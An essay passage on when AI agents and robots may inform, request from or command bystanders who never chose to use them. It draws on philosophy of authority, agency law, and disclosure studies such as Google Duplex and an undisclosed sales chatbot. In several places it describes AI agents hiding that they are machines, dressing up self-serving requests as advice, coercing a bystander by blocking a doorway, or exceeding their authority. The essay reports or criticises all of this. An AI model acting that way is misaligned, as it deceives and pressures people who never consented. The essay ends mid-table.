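# How an AI agent should give instructions to people who never chose to use it

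## Who counts as a bystander and what counts as an instruction

An AI agent is a software system that takes actions for someone as well as producing text. It books tables, buys things and sends messages, and if it has a robot body, it carries loads through buildings. Much of this work depends on people who have no connection with the agent's owner and never chose to use the agent, so it often has to ask or tell one of them to do something. Designers have to decide when and how an agent may do this. They can draw on human-robot interaction research, the philosophy of language and the law of agency.

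Three invented cases show the range.

A delivery robot is taking medicines to a ward on the sixth floor of a hospital. When the lift arrives, there is a visitor inside who is bringing her father clean clothes. There is no room for both, so the robot asks her to step out and wait for the next lift.

At 7:30 on a Friday evening, a voice agent phones a restaurant for a diner who thinks he may have booked the wrong night. It asks the worker who picks up to check the date of his booking.

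A personal agent is helping its user with an insurance claim. It emails a retired surveyor, who once inspected her house for somebody else and has never heard of her, and asks him for a copy of his report by Friday.

### Principals and bystanders

The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts and whose instructions it gives weight to. Here the principals are the hospital, the diner and the woman with the claim. An agent may have several. If the company that sells the voice service limits what the diner can tell the agent to do, that company is a principal too. The word comes from the law of agency. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, uses it in the same sense and adds that the interests of other people in the conversation also count.

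A bystander is a person the agent addresses or affects who is not its principal and did not choose to use it. The visitor, the restaurant worker and the surveyor all qualify. Robotics researchers were late to study this group. The workshop *The Forgotten in HRI* (2020) argued that the field should include people who never sought out a robot but find themselves near one, and called them "incidentally copresent persons". *Peek into the ‘White-Box’* (2025), a field study of an urban robot, uses "bystanders" for people who happened to walk past it. Both terms suit people who are physically near a robot, but the definition here is wider because it must also cover people like the surveyor, who only received an email.

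Bystander is a role, and a person can move in and out of it within minutes. A dinner guest who tells her host's smart speaker to set a timer for the potatoes is, at that point, a user. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define the user as whoever makes the initial request for an agent's services. Askell and colleagues also use a person's role in the conversation to distinguish users from operators, the businesses that deploy the model. Ten minutes later, the speaker announces that the host's taxi has arrived and asks the owner of the blue car to move it off the drive. The guest owns the blue car. She is now a bystander, and her earlier request does not oblige her to follow the speaker's instruction.

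However, talking to an agent is not enough to make someone its principal. If the restaurant worker asks the voice agent to spell the diner's surname, it should do so, but it is still acting for the diner. Staff are harder to classify, because the same hospital can employ both users and bystanders. A nurse who loads the hospital robot and sends it off is its user for that trip, while a colleague who meets it in a corridor is a bystander.

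### From plain information to command

A directive is any utterance meant to get someone to do something, from a hint to a command. Wording alone does not show which kind it is. Hobbes observed in *Leviathan* that command and counsel both use the words "do this", and that people confuse the two unless they consider who is speaking, to whom and on what occasion. A directive can also be phrased as a statement of fact. *Speech Acts*, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on what people do by speaking, gives the example of a passenger in a crowded subway who says "You're standing on my foot". The man who hears this knows he should move. A robot that stops at an occupied lift and remarks that its delivery is late has also given a directive to the people inside.

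The kinds differ in what the speaker claims about being followed.

| Kind | In the lift | What the speaker claims |
|---|---|---|
| Plain information | "The other lift is two floors away." | That the statement is true. |
| Warning | "Keep clear of my left side, because the load can shift when I turn." | Knowledge of a danger. No right to be followed: the visitor ignores it at her own risk. |
| Advice | "Take the other lift, which will reach your floor sooner." | Knowledge of what would be good for her. No right to be followed. |
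| Request | "Could you take the next lift, so that I can deliver these medicines?" | That she now has a reason to help. The decision stays with her. |
| Command | "Leave the lift." | Authority to put her under an obligation. |

Lewis (2018), in *The Discretionary Normativity of Requests*, sorts such utterances by whether speaking creates a new reason to act and whether that reason obliges the hearer. Commands and requests both create new reasons, but only a command obliges. Plain information only tells the hearer about reasons that already existed. Warnings and advice are closest to this category, since a load that is about to shift will do so whether or not the robot speaks. Lewis also includes demands, which hold the hearer to an obligation she already had. "This lift is reserved for deliveries until noon, so please step out" is a demand in his sense. Robots in managed buildings will probably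 use many sentences like this, and a designer can check them by finding out whether the hospital reserved the lift.

According to *Speech Acts*, someone who gives a command speaks as a person in authority. An act that needs authority misfires without it, so an onlooker at the dock who declares a ship's name has not named the ship. Likewise, if the hospital has given the robot no authority over visitors, or had none to give, "Leave the lift" does not oblige a visitor to leave. The visitor might still leave. Owens, in *What Is the Problem with Authority*, gives the example of bank robbers, who use the imperative without presenting themselves as entitled to the money. Compliance means doing what a directive says, for whatever reason. It is therefore poor evidence of standing, which is what entitles a speaker to issue a given kind of directive to a given person.

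Politeness does not turn a command into a request. Lewis imagines a kindly bus mechanic who says "please" when she asks her apprentice to change the oil on a bus. An apprentice who thought this was optional would have badly misunderstood her. In practice, what happens after a refusal shows whether an instruction was a command. A robot that says "could you" and then sits in the doorway until the visitor gives in has given her a command.

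Advice is probably the easiest kind of instruction to abuse. A robot might tell someone "You would be more comfortable in the next lift" only because it needs this one. Hobbes called advice that the speaker presses hard "exhortation", and thought the long urging showed that the advice served the speaker. If the principal is the one who gains, the agent is making a request, and designers should have it phrase the instruction as one.

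Philosophers disagree about why a request gives someone a reason to act, and the disagreement matters more for machines than for people. Lewis holds that a request works only if the hearer values the person asking in a certain way, which is optional. Weltman (2023), in *What Makes Requests Normative?*, replies that a request gives the hearer reasons only by revealing facts that bear on what she should do. Mossé, in *How Requests Create Reasons*, bases the reasons on duties such as mutual aid, which let people choose when and whom they help. On this account, the person asking must be someone the duty could benefit. For simplicity, Mossé considers only requests that people make on their own behalf.

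On all of these accounts, a delivery robot's request has little force on its own. Few visitors will value the robot in the way Lewis has in mind, and the candidate for mutual aid is the patient waiting for the medicines, not the robot. Whichever account is right, an agent's request seems to get its force from the people the agent acts for, so an agent that conceals them gives the hearer little basis for deciding whether to comply.

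### What an instruction costs, and who pays

Imposition is the time, effort, risk, or loss of privacy or freedom that comes with following a directive. The same words can impose very different amounts depending on the person's circumstances, and the agent can see almost none of those circumstances. The visitor loses two minutes, but if she is on crutches and the other lift is out of order, the robot has sent her towards six flights of stairs. The restaurant worker leaves a queue at the door and may end up reading out a customer's booking to a caller she cannot identify. The surveyor faces an afternoon in the attic, and the report may belong to a former client who would not want it shared.

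An instruction can burden even people who never comply with it. In *Peek into the ‘White-Box’*, most passers-by walked past the robot without noticing it. When the researchers added a sound, more of them looked, including people absorbed in their phones. A glance is a trivial effort, but a machine that speaks draws it from people before they have agreed to anything. Being asked for something also creates a burden. In Mossé's example, you see a stranger lost in the subway and tell yourself you will help the next one. Once the stranger asks you for directions, you must either help or have a reason for not helping this time. Even a silent machine can impose on people. *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets*, a 2024 study of video recordings, describes robots as "granted passage" by the practical work of the people already there.

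Agents also impose on their users, but a user picked the product, accepted its terms, and can usually change a setting or stop using it. The visitor did none of this, and she may not know whether the hospital, the manufacturer or a software supplier is responsible for what the robot does.

Much of the thinking about controlling agents overlooks bystanders. Feng and colleagues grade an agent's autonomy by its user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver down to observer. That scale is sensible for its purpose, but it has no place for a bystander. Reducing the agent's autonomy would not help the surveyor much either, because if the user has to approve every email, she still decides what reaches his inbox. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) frames the problem as whose consent governs an agent's effects on people who never interacted with it.

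Agency law has long dealt with outsiders. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that computer science considers an agent and the person who gives it an objective, while agency law adds the third party with whom the agent deals. The law protects third parties by letting them treat the agent as the principal if nobody discloses the principal, and by assuming that an agent warrants its own authority to act. These rules concern transactions, such as a purchase from a seller, so they would help a surveyor who sold his report to the agent more than they would help the woman in the lift, who is not making a deal with anyone.

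Developers' public documents give a bystander little help. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined 63 research papers, technical documents and governance texts about agents. Thirty clearly acknowledged effects on third parties, but only one clearly described a way for a person to challenge an action and have it reviewed, and it dealt with the design of contestable AI in general rather than a working agent. They note that an affected person may get no notice that an agent acted and have no reference number to quote. One coder did most of the classifying, and companies may have complaint routes that they do not publish, so the count measures what an outsider can find out, which is roughly the bystander's position.

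### One policy, many encounters

A hospital porter who wants the lift decides each time whether to ask a visitor to give it up, and he can see if the visitor is on crutches. Robots with the same software all follow the same policy. If a robot's request takes one minute of a visitor's time, a million such requests take almost 17,000 hours from people who mostly get nothing in return. If one visitor in ten thousand cannot safely use the alternative, the same million requests put a hundred people at risk, and no single visitor can notice the pattern.

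Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, give the accumulation of small losses a mathematical form. They measure a person's empowerment as the mutual information between her next several actions and the state of the world after them, which is roughly how far her choices still decide where things end up. Adding this up over a whole run, with later steps discounted, gives a total, J. The loss to a bystander is then

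D = J(with a reference assistant) − J(with the actual assistant),

where the reference might be an assistant that acts at random. If D is above zero, the actual assistant has disempowered her.

Their main theorem concerns actions that help the user but harm the bystander. Let η be how much more often, in total, the assistant takes such actions than the reference would, let δ be the least harm each one does to the bystander, and let ε be the most she gains from everything else the assistant does. She ends up worse off whenever ηδ is greater than ε, which can happen even when δ is tiny if η is large enough. In one of their examples, a scheduling assistant keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager. It does not aim to harm the rest of the team, but they find it harder to coordinate their own work.

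Yang and colleagues also ran simulations on small grids, in which an assistant moved boxes to help one agent while another pursued its own goals. Depending on the condition, the assistant disempowered the second agent in 27 to 96 per cent of the generated layouts. Those percentages do not carry over to lifts and telephones, since the assistant never spoke and the simulated bystanders never adapted to it. The rate changed sharply with the assistant's objective even when the layouts stayed the same. This result is more useful to designers because it shows that the harm depended on the assistant's policy, which they can change for every later encounter at once.

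Anyone writing a policy on instructions to bystanders must first decide whether the agent may direct the person at all, because no wording can justify a directive that the agent had no standing to issue. The next decision is how the agent discloses that it is an AI, for whom it acts and why it is addressing the person. Wording and tone come after that, followed by what the agent does when the person refuses or walks past. These answers are harder to apply in emergencies, which leave no time to work through them, and in writing, when a delegated agent messages, books and pays other people for its user, because the recipient may see only a line of text and a deadline. Once these questions are settled, a developer can write the rule down, train a model to follow it and test whether it does.

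## Deciding whether the agent may direct this person at all

A user's control over an agent doesn't extend to the people the agent contacts. If the woman with the insurance claim tells her agent to email the surveyor, the agent should do it. But she has no authority over the surveyor, who doesn't work for her. He did his inspection for somebody else and owes her nothing. Her agent has no more authority over him than she does, so it can ask for the report but not demand it.

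*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) argues that a delegate needs no entitlement of its own, because it exercises one that its principal already holds. It concludes that someone who may use a website should ordinarily be able to send an agent instead. By the same principle, an agent cannot exercise an entitlement that its principal lacks. Pattison and colleagues also report that a preliminary injunction in Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity points towards a standard under which, even for access, an agent needs authorisation from the platform as well as from the user.

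An agent's right to direct a bystander might come from the law, the owner of the place, the bystander's own agreement, superior knowledge or urgent need. The first three can support a command, but they rarely cover what the agent wants the bystander to do. Agents can appeal to knowledge and urgency much more often, but these usually support something weaker than a command.

### Law, property and agreement

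Traffic law requires people to obey a machine, the red traffic light, and fixes what the light can make them do. A legislature could give robots at roadworks the same status. Without such a law, a robot that tells a cyclist to get off and walk is at most relaying a rule that already applies to him.

In *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint*, Darwall (2007) distinguishes having a reason to do something from being accountable to someone for doing it. If a man is standing on your foot, showing him that it hurts gives him a reason to move. If you demand that he move, you can also complain if he stays. Darwall thinks other people can make this demand too, as members of a moral community who hold one another to account. A robot is a doubtful member of that community because nobody can hold it to account in return. When a robot quotes a rule to a cyclist, its designer should therefore think of it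 as a sign that conveys the rule, without assuming it has standing to demand that the cyclist comply.

The owner of a place can set conditions on who enters and what they do there. A hospital can reserve a lift for deliveries and have a robot announce this, as a porter would. The condition must exist before the robot announces it, and it must concern the use of the building. Controlling the lifts does not entitle the hospital to make a visitor carry a parcel to the sixth floor. The hospital also lacks this authority when its robot is on the public pavement, where the hospital is just another user. If the robot belongs to a courier company, it is a visitor to the building, and the company has no claim on the lift until the hospital grants one.

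Owners can also set bad conditions. Pattison and colleagues argue that platforms should restrict agents only to prevent concrete harms, and by the least restrictive means available. The same test works for rules that favour robots over people. A rule that makes visitors get out of a lift for a robot is hard to defend if the robot could wait ninety seconds for the next one.

An agent's authority to direct a bystander is most secure when it comes from the bystander's own agreement. *Occam's Razor and Non-Voluntarist Accounts of Political Authority* rejects most claims to authority but accepts those based on agreement. It imagines a country called Consentia, where every citizen has expressly agreed to obey the law. A reckless driver there endangers people, as she would anywhere, but she also ignores an authority she helped to set up.

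A bystander can agree on the spot to take orders from a robot, but walking into a hospital does not count as agreeing to take orders from its robots. Suppose a robot asks a passer-by to guide it around some scaffolding and he says yes. If it then tells him to move left, he should move left or say that he is stopping. His agreement covers only that task, and he can end it when he likes. An agent cannot rely on agreement it got by deceit, for example by posing as a member of staff.

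### Whether knowing better gives a right to command

A robot may know that a footbridge has closed when a pedestrian walking towards the bridge does not. The best-known argument that such knowledge can create authority comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. In *The Problem of Authority*, he describes the problem as "the possible justification of subjecting one's will to that of another". His solution in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) is the service conception, which holds that an authority must serve the people under it.

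Raz's account of authority centres on the normal justification thesis, which McBride (2011) quotes in full in *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority*. The normal way to show that one person has authority over another is to show that the second would probably comply better with reasons that already apply to her if she accepted the first's directives as binding than if she worked from those reasons herself. A directive that passes this test is a pre-emptive reason, which replaces some of her own reasons instead of being weighed with them. *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority* (Star and Delmas, 2011) illustrates this with a speed limit. Drivers who keep to it will probably do better over the years than drivers who work out a safe speed for themselves on every road.

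Raz adds an independence condition, which requires that following the right reasons be more important in the matter than deciding for oneself. Finding a way round a closed footbridge easily meets this condition, but the hospital visitor's choice between sitting up all night with her father and going home to sleep does not, however much the hospital knows about recovery times.

The dependence thesis further requires that directives rest on reasons that already apply to the person. This excludes many of the requests agents make of bystanders. The patient's need for medicine may be a reason for the visitor to give up the lift, but the courier company's wish to finish its round by noon is not. Even perfect information about the delivery schedule gives the robot no authority over her.

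Darwall objects that knowing better does not give anyone a right to command. In his example, which McBride recounts, Darwall has good reasons to save for retirement and would save more sensibly if he did what a financial expert told him. The expert still has no standing to order him to invest, and he has no obligation to obey her. Darwall argues in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* (2011) that the benefits of obedience are reasons of the wrong kind, because they show that it would be useful to treat someone as an authority, not that she is one.

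Darwall thinks authority belongs to relationships in which people answer to each other. A sergeant who orders a private to do ten push-ups assumes that he can recognise her authority and hold himself responsible for obeying. Darwall thinks this assumption distinguishes an order from a threat. Star and Delmas report another of his examples, an alarm clock with a recorded voice that says "You must get out of bed now!" The clock has no standing to issue directives and cannot hold the sleeper accountable, so he does not disobey anyone by going back to sleep, even if he might do well to treat the message as binding.

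Raz agrees that the financial expert has no authority but denies that she is a counterexample. She gave Darwall good evidence, but once she has named a fund and he believes her, he knows what she knows about where to invest, so she no longer knows better on that question. As McBride sets out this reply, an instruction does more than provide evidence only when it settles something that was open, such as which side of the road everyone should drive on. McBride also draws out the condition that the person must be able to know that the authority knows better. Placani, in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, states this condition as an ability to form reliable beliefs that the authority is legitimate.

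Star and Delmas defend Raz more boldly. They suspect that people share Darwall's intuition because people doubt that anyone knows what is best for another adult. They think that if a teacher did know, and her student had good grounds for believing it, calling her an authority would no longer seem odd. They even see no reason why an alarm clock could not have practical authority in the most general sense. However, they offer Raz a way to deny practical authority to a stranger who has secretly gathered accurate information about you and arrives with a life-changing directive. You have no well-grounded trust in him, so you don't meet the conditions that his authority over you would require.

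An agent that meets a bystander once is usually in this stranger's position. The disagreement about alarm clocks therefore matters less to designers than it might seem. Darwall would say that the robot at the footbridge never had a right to command, and Raz's reply implies that the pedestrian doesn't need a command once the robot has convincingly explained the closure. On both views, the robot should tell her what it knows.

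Raz and Darwall differ on cases of coordination. Suppose two streams of pedestrians meet at a narrow gap, and any order of passing will do if everyone follows the same one. Under Raz's test, whatever signals the order, even a robot, could have authority, provided people can see that it works. Darwall would still ask what entitles the robot to direct anybody. In *The Role of Authority*, Hershovitz (2010) argues that being able to play a role does not establish authority, and that the practice containing the role needs justifying too. This seems right for robots. A contractor who appoints a human marshal normally trains her and answers for her mistakes, and a robot that can direct people through a gap equally well also needs somebody to appoint it and answer for it.

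### A detour with a stale map

Raz's test compares how well people do with and without the directive, so a designer can put numbers into it. The following ones are invented. A street is closed, and pedestrians who choose their own way round pick the right detour 70 per cent of the time. A robot at the barrier is right 95 per cent of the time when its map is current, which is the case on 80 per cent of days. On the other days the map is stale, and the robot is right only 40 per cent of the time. Its overall accuracy is

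0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 40% = 76% + 8% = 84%.

| Policy | Current map | Stale map | All days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians choose for themselves | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Pedestrians always follow the robot | 95% | 40% | 84% |
| The robot directs people only when its map is current | 95% | 70% | 90% |

On average the robot passes, since 84 is more than 70. But on days when its map is stale, it fails badly, because 600 of every thousand people who follow it go the wrong way, compared with 300 without its directions. The average hides this failure so well that, with these accuracies, the robot would pass the overall test even if its map were stale on up to 45 per cent of days.

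Someone could defend the average on Raz's behalf, but only where nobody can pick out the bad cases in advance. A speed limit can be worth obeying even though it is sometimes too low for the conditions, because a driver who overrode it whenever she felt sure would lose the benefit of having it. *Occam's Razor and Non-Voluntarist Accounts of Political Authority* borrows a comparison from the philosopher J. J. C. Smart, in which a nautical almanac is right 99 per cent of the time but gives sailors no reason to follow it when it is wrong. Sailors may have no way of telling when that is. The robot's bad cases, however, have an old map in common, and the robot can check the map's date, so the average doesn't justify its instructions in those cases.

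The pedestrian cannot tell whether the robot's map is current, because the robot looks and sounds the same either way. The robot must therefore detect when its map is out of date. It should also tell her when the map was last updated, because otherwise she has little basis for trusting its directions over her own judgment, even when its information is better than hers.

No detector is perfect. Let s be the share of stale days that the robot catches, and f the share of good days on which it wrongly decides that its map is stale. Each stale day it catches lifts accuracy from 40 to 70 per cent, and each false alarm lowers it from 95 to 70. Overall accuracy, in per cent, is then

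84 + 6s − 20f.

A detector that catches 90 per cent of stale days and raises false alarms on 10 per cent of good ones brings the figure to 87.4. If it catches every stale day but silences the robot on 30 per cent of good days, the gain disappears. A designer might still accept some false alarms, because a wrong direction from the robot can do more harm than a pedestrian's own mistake, for example by sending a wheelchair user to a flight of steps.

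The calculation assumes that people left to themselves are still right 70 per cent of the time. But people who have followed the robot every morning for a month may have stopped reading the signs. This overtrust would make the robot's silence less valuable than it appears in the table.

The 70 per cent is also an average across people. A postman who has walked the area for twenty years may be right 99 per cent of the time, so the robot fails Raz's test for him even with a perfect map. The robot cannot tell by looking at him that he knows the area. If it gives its directions as information, he can ignore them without having to argue, and a tourist behind him can still follow them.

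### Whether urgent need gives a right to command

The strongest case for authority without agreement is an example in the philosopher David Estlund's *Democratic Authority* (2008). A plane has crashed and most of the passengers are badly injured. An unhurt flight attendant starts a rescue that she cannot manage alone, so she tells Joe, who is also unhurt, "You! I need you to do as I say!" Joe refuses to accept her authority, but Estlund holds that he is under it anyway.

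Estlund's theory is called normative consent. Everyone accepts that consent can be void, as when a con artist persuades a victim to promise him her savings. Estlund thinks a refusal can also be void. *Reply to Copp, Gaus, Richardson, and Edmundson* (Estlund 2011) makes the argument for democratic states, and it can be applied to Joe. If he had consented, the attendant would have authority over him. It is wrong for him to refuse, and a wrongful refusal is void, so he is under her authority just as if he had consented. The argument also covers a passenger whom she never asked for consent, because refusing would not have freed him either.

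Critics doubt that the attendant's command creates the duty. In *On Estlund's democratic authority*, Enoch distinguishes between a state's authority, which is its ability to create duties by commanding, and its legitimacy, which is whether it may issue and enforce its commands. *Occam's Razor and Non-Voluntarist Accounts of Political Authority* attributes to Enoch, Raz, Darwall and Estlund the view that authority requires the instruction itself to be the ground of the duty. A request can also create a reason, as Lewis held, but it leaves the hearer free to decline.

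Many urgent instructions fail this test. When a drowning swimmer shouts "Get in and help me!", a strong swimmer on the bank ought to go in, but Estlund accepts that the drowning swimmer has no authority, because "I'm drowning!" would have produced the same duty. Likewise, once a station robot announces "A man has collapsed by the ticket machines", people know enough to have a duty to help. Adding "please fetch the defibrillator from the wall behind you" is useful because people may not know where it is, but the duty still comes from the man's need for help.

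Cases where people need to coordinate are harder to explain without authority. In an example by the legal philosopher William Edmundson, a former child actor called George "Foghorn" Wilson starts ordering people around after a plane crash. Everyone should follow him because his voice is the only one that carries over the noise. *Occam's Razor* concludes that Wilson needs no special status, since his orders will work and nobody else can be heard. It reaches the same conclusion about the flight attendant, because the importance of helping the injured is enough to explain why Joe should do what she says. A robot with a loudspeaker would be in the same position as Wilson if its voice were the only one people could hear.

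Estlund replies that someone can make a mistake and still have authority. Suppose the attendant sends Joe for bandages, but Joe correctly believes that they should look for water first. Joe should still fetch the bandages unless the stakes are especially high. Foghorn's leadership, by contrast, ends as soon as he points people the wrong way. If we had to follow Foghorn even when he was wrong, Estlund says, his position would begin to look like a kind of authority.

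*Occam's Razor* answers with a dilemma. If Joe's disobedience would start a panic in which every passenger goes off alone, the danger of panic explains why he should obey. If it would do no harm, he may as well get the water. The dilemma seems sound to the extent that every good reason to obey can be stated without mentioning authority. Estlund's account may still better describe how people in a rescue need to think, since a passenger who reconsiders whether to obey at every order is not much help.

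An agent cannot safely rely on normative consent even if Estlund is right. The theory applies only when refusing would be wrong, and this depends on facts about the person that the agent usually cannot see. Joe might have a good reason to refuse, such as a broken rib or a daughter in row 30. Programming an agent to treat any unreasonable refusal as a yes would also stretch the theory. Edmundson raises the case of a rich man who wrongly refuses five dollars to a starving one, and asks whether the rich man now counts as having given it. Estlund answers that his theory does not imply this, because it covers obligations to obey and not transfers of money. So a delegated agent that thinks a seller was wrong to refuse a refund cannot use the theory to justify taking the money.

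Urgency justifies speaking up, loudly if necessary, and can justify a request that would ordinarily be an imposition, but it does not by itself give the agent authority over anyone. Whether people follow machines in evacuations and resuscitation, and whether they should, depends partly on evidence that belongs in the discussion of emergencies.

### What the bystander may rely on

Agency law uses "authority" differently, to mean an agent's power to act for its principal and so to commit the principal. It never means power over the third party. If the diner's voice agent has authority to move his booking to Saturday, the restaurant can hold him to Saturday, but the agent cannot order the restaurant to find him a table.

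According to *AI Agents and the Law*, an agent's actual authority comes from what the principal has told it to do, and includes implied authority to do whatever the agent reasonably understands the task to need. If someone tells an agent to send a document overnight without naming a courier, the agent may choose one. If the principal set a limit of $100 and a human agent spends $150, the agent may have to pay the difference.

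A third party usually cannot see the principal's instructions to the agent, so the law also recognises apparent authority. This rests on signs the principal is responsible for, such as a job title, business card or email signature. A seller may rely on these signs and hold the principal to a contract even if the agent had no express or implied authority to make it. The principal carries the risk because the principal can control the signs. An agent's unsupported claim to speak for somebody is much weaker evidence of authority.

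Under the warranty of authority, a third party can sue an agent who exceeds its authority and causes them to lose money, so they don't have to check what the principal told the agent. This works with people because they have money and reputations to lose. *AI Agents and the Law* points out that software faces no such penalties. If the voice agent cancels a table for eight without authority and the table stays empty, the restaurant gains nothing by suing the program. The paper suggests that courts may come to hold developers liable for harm when they hide an agent's existence or whom it works for.

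The company operating a voice agent can act without waiting for the courts. It can promise to cover losses that businesses, such as restaurants, suffer when the agent exceeds its authority, and give them a way to claim. It can also stop the agent from claiming authority that the user's instructions don't give it.

The idea behind apparent authority is useful outside commerce too. A hospital that puts its badge on a robot encourages visitors to believe that the hospital takes responsibility for what the robot tells them. If the robot says the lift is reserved and a visitor steps out, the hospital should not be able to answer her complaint by saying nobody told the robot to say that.

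### Choosing between silence, information, a request and a command

A designer can turn all this into a procedure. The agent takes the steps in order and stops at the first outcome that meets the need.

1. **Check whether the agent needs this person at all.** If it can wait, take another route or go back to its user, it should say nothing. The exception is when she is in danger or would clearly want to know something.
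2. **Check the facts that the message depends on.** The agent should drop any claim that it cannot currently support, such as a direction from a stale map. If nothing useful is left, it says nothing.
3. **Inform her, if the facts give her reason enough for her own sake or for someone in need.** This covers detours, hazards and the man by the ticket machines. It does not cover favours to the principal that the agent has dressed up as advice.
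4. **Request, if the principal could properly ask for the same thing in person.** The imposition must be one that a stranger could reasonably be asked to bear, and she must be free to refuse. If the principal could not properly ask, neither can the agent.
5. **Command only with a grant of authority.** The law, the owner of the place or the bystander's own agreement must cover this person and this matter. Someone who holds that authority must have given the agent the job of issuing this instruction, and the bystander must be able to find out who it was. If any of this is missing, the agent makes a request or says nothing.

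For a routine delivery, the hospital robot waits for the next lift. If the medicines are urgent, it asks the visitor to leave the lift. It can tell the visitor to leave only if the hospital has reserved the lift and given the robot the job of enforcing the reservation, and even then a request will often be enough.

The voice agent may ask the restaurant about the diner's booking because the diner could call and ask about it himself. The surveyor's report, however, may belong to his former client. If it does, the woman with the claim could not properly ask him to hand it over. She could ask whether he would check with the client first, so her agent should send that request instead.

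The robot at the closed street may need to combine a command and information in one sentence, such as "This street is closed, so take Mill Lane." The first half is a prohibition, which the robot can issue as a command if the highway authority has closed the street and given the robot the job of telling people not to enter. The second half is only information, and the robot should leave it out if the map is out of date.

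## Telling people what is addressing them and how to decline

A diner may have a voice agent phone a restaurant for him because he could have phoned it himself, but the worker who picks up hasn't agreed to talk to a machine. Ordinary consent requires a person to know what she is agreeing to, to be able to refuse without losing much, and to agree beforehand. The diner could meet all three conditions when he signed up for the service, but the worker can't, because the agent has interrupted her before she knows what it is. Asking "Do you agree to speak to an AI?" would take about as long as asking about the booking.

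Four things can partly substitute for consent when an agent instructs a person who never chose to use it. The agent can tell her what is speaking, for whom and why. It can ask little of her, which limits what she loses if she would have said no. It can give her a real way to stop, with consequences she can bear, and a way to complain so that a mistake can be corrected afterwards. How much of each she needs depends on the request. A robot that says "excuse me" in a corridor doesn't have to recite a complaints number, but an agent that asks for a customer's personal details should provide all four.

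### Google Duplex and the calls that followed

In May 2018 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played recordings at a developer conference of a voice system called Duplex booking a haircut and phoning a restaurant. It said "um" and "mm-hmm", and the people who answered gave no sign of knowing they were talking to software. Critics accused Google of deceiving the people it called. Within days the company promised to build in disclosure, and by the end of June Duplex began its demonstration calls by saying that it was Google's automated booking service and that the call was being recorded.

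Google's engineers used the hesitations to cover pauses while the system was processing. But a person who doesn't know she is talking to a machine loses the chance to respond differently, even if the restaurant wants bookings and loses nothing by taking one from a machine. If she knew, she might repeat the date more carefully, object to the recording, or be more cautious about reading out a customer's details.

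Duplex also showed how a disclosure could wrongly identify a human caller as software. Chen and Metz reported in the *New York Times* in 2019 that people in call centres started about a quarter of Duplex calls, and that a person stepped in during about 15 per cent of those that software had started. An announcement made at the start of a call can therefore become false during it. The worker should hear when a person takes over, and again if the software comes back.

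Google kept the announcement in its later services. In 2025 it launched a feature for US users that phones local businesses to ask about prices and availability. Each call opened with an announcement that an automated system was calling for a user, and businesses could opt out in their Google profile settings. Opting out does more for a business than hanging up because it also stops future calls, but it covers only Google's agent. If twenty companies offer such a service, a restaurant that wants no calls has to find twenty settings, some of them at companies where it has no account.

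### What disclosure costs in cooperation

Companies have a commercial reason not to tell people they are talking to a machine. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to sales calls from a chatbot or a human worker. When the chatbot did not disclose that it was a machine, it sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When it disclosed this before the conversation, purchases fell by almost 80 per cent. Customers who knew were curt with it and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Disclosing later reduced the loss, but by then customers had already talked to the chatbot without knowing what it was.

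Prejudice probably caused some of the lost sales, since the chatbot was just as competent whether or not customers knew what it was. But customers are entitled to refuse to buy from a machine, so the company had no claim to sales that depended on their not knowing they were talking to one.

Studies of cooperation games, where nothing is being sold, give a similar result. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player gains in any one round by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate. Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) had people play it with a human or a bot and told them, truthfully or falsely, which it was. Bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but disclosing that they were bots removed this advantage. Participants remained biased against a cooperative bot even after playing many rounds with it.

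People may treat an agent less well than they would treat its user, even when the agent names the user. *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024) tested something close to this online with 3,552 participants, using two-player games in which ChatGPT could decide for the other player. Participants who knew that it had done so were less fair, less trusting and less cooperative, even though their choices still affected another person. The effect disappeared when they were unsure whether a person or ChatGPT was deciding. An agent should still name its user, because the worker needs to know whom she is helping.

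The penalty varies. Luo and colleagues found a smaller penalty among customers with experience of AI. In *Human Cooperation with Artificial Agents Varies Across Countries*, Karpus and colleagues (2025) found that Americans cooperated less with artificial agents than with humans, while people in Japan treated both alike. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policy under different labels. Telling readers that an AI had written the text did not make it detectably less persuasive.

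None of these experiments tested a 20-second call about an existing booking, where the restaurant has an interest in getting the date right. I expect disclosure to cause fewer hang-ups there than on a sales call, but a company running a voice agent can check by counting them. If hang-ups are common, the diner can make the call himself.

### Why people do what a robot asks

*More Than Trust* (Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues, 2024) gives designers good reason not to infer consent after the fact when a worker hears the disclosure and then checks the booking. Robotics researchers often treat following a robot as a sign of trusting it. This team asked people why they would comply, and deliberately avoided mentioning trust.

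The studies used three scenarios. In the first, a robot tells someone to follow it to the assembly point during a fire alarm. In the second, a robot asks someone to place a driving licence or other ID on its back. In the third, a robot says that a cleaning robot has malfunctioned and asks someone to unplug its internet cable. In one study, 46 people recruited at a university watched videos of two robots, one with a roughly human upper body and the other a small box on wheels. In another, 50 people answered questions about the scenarios online.

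| Share who said they would comply | Fire | ID | Cable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video, robot with a human-like upper body | 93% | 25% | 66% |
| Video, box on wheels | 79% | 38% | 88% |
| Online, no information about who sent it | 94% | 26% | 32% |
| Online, sent by a specialist such as a fire marshal | 96% | 38% | 44% |

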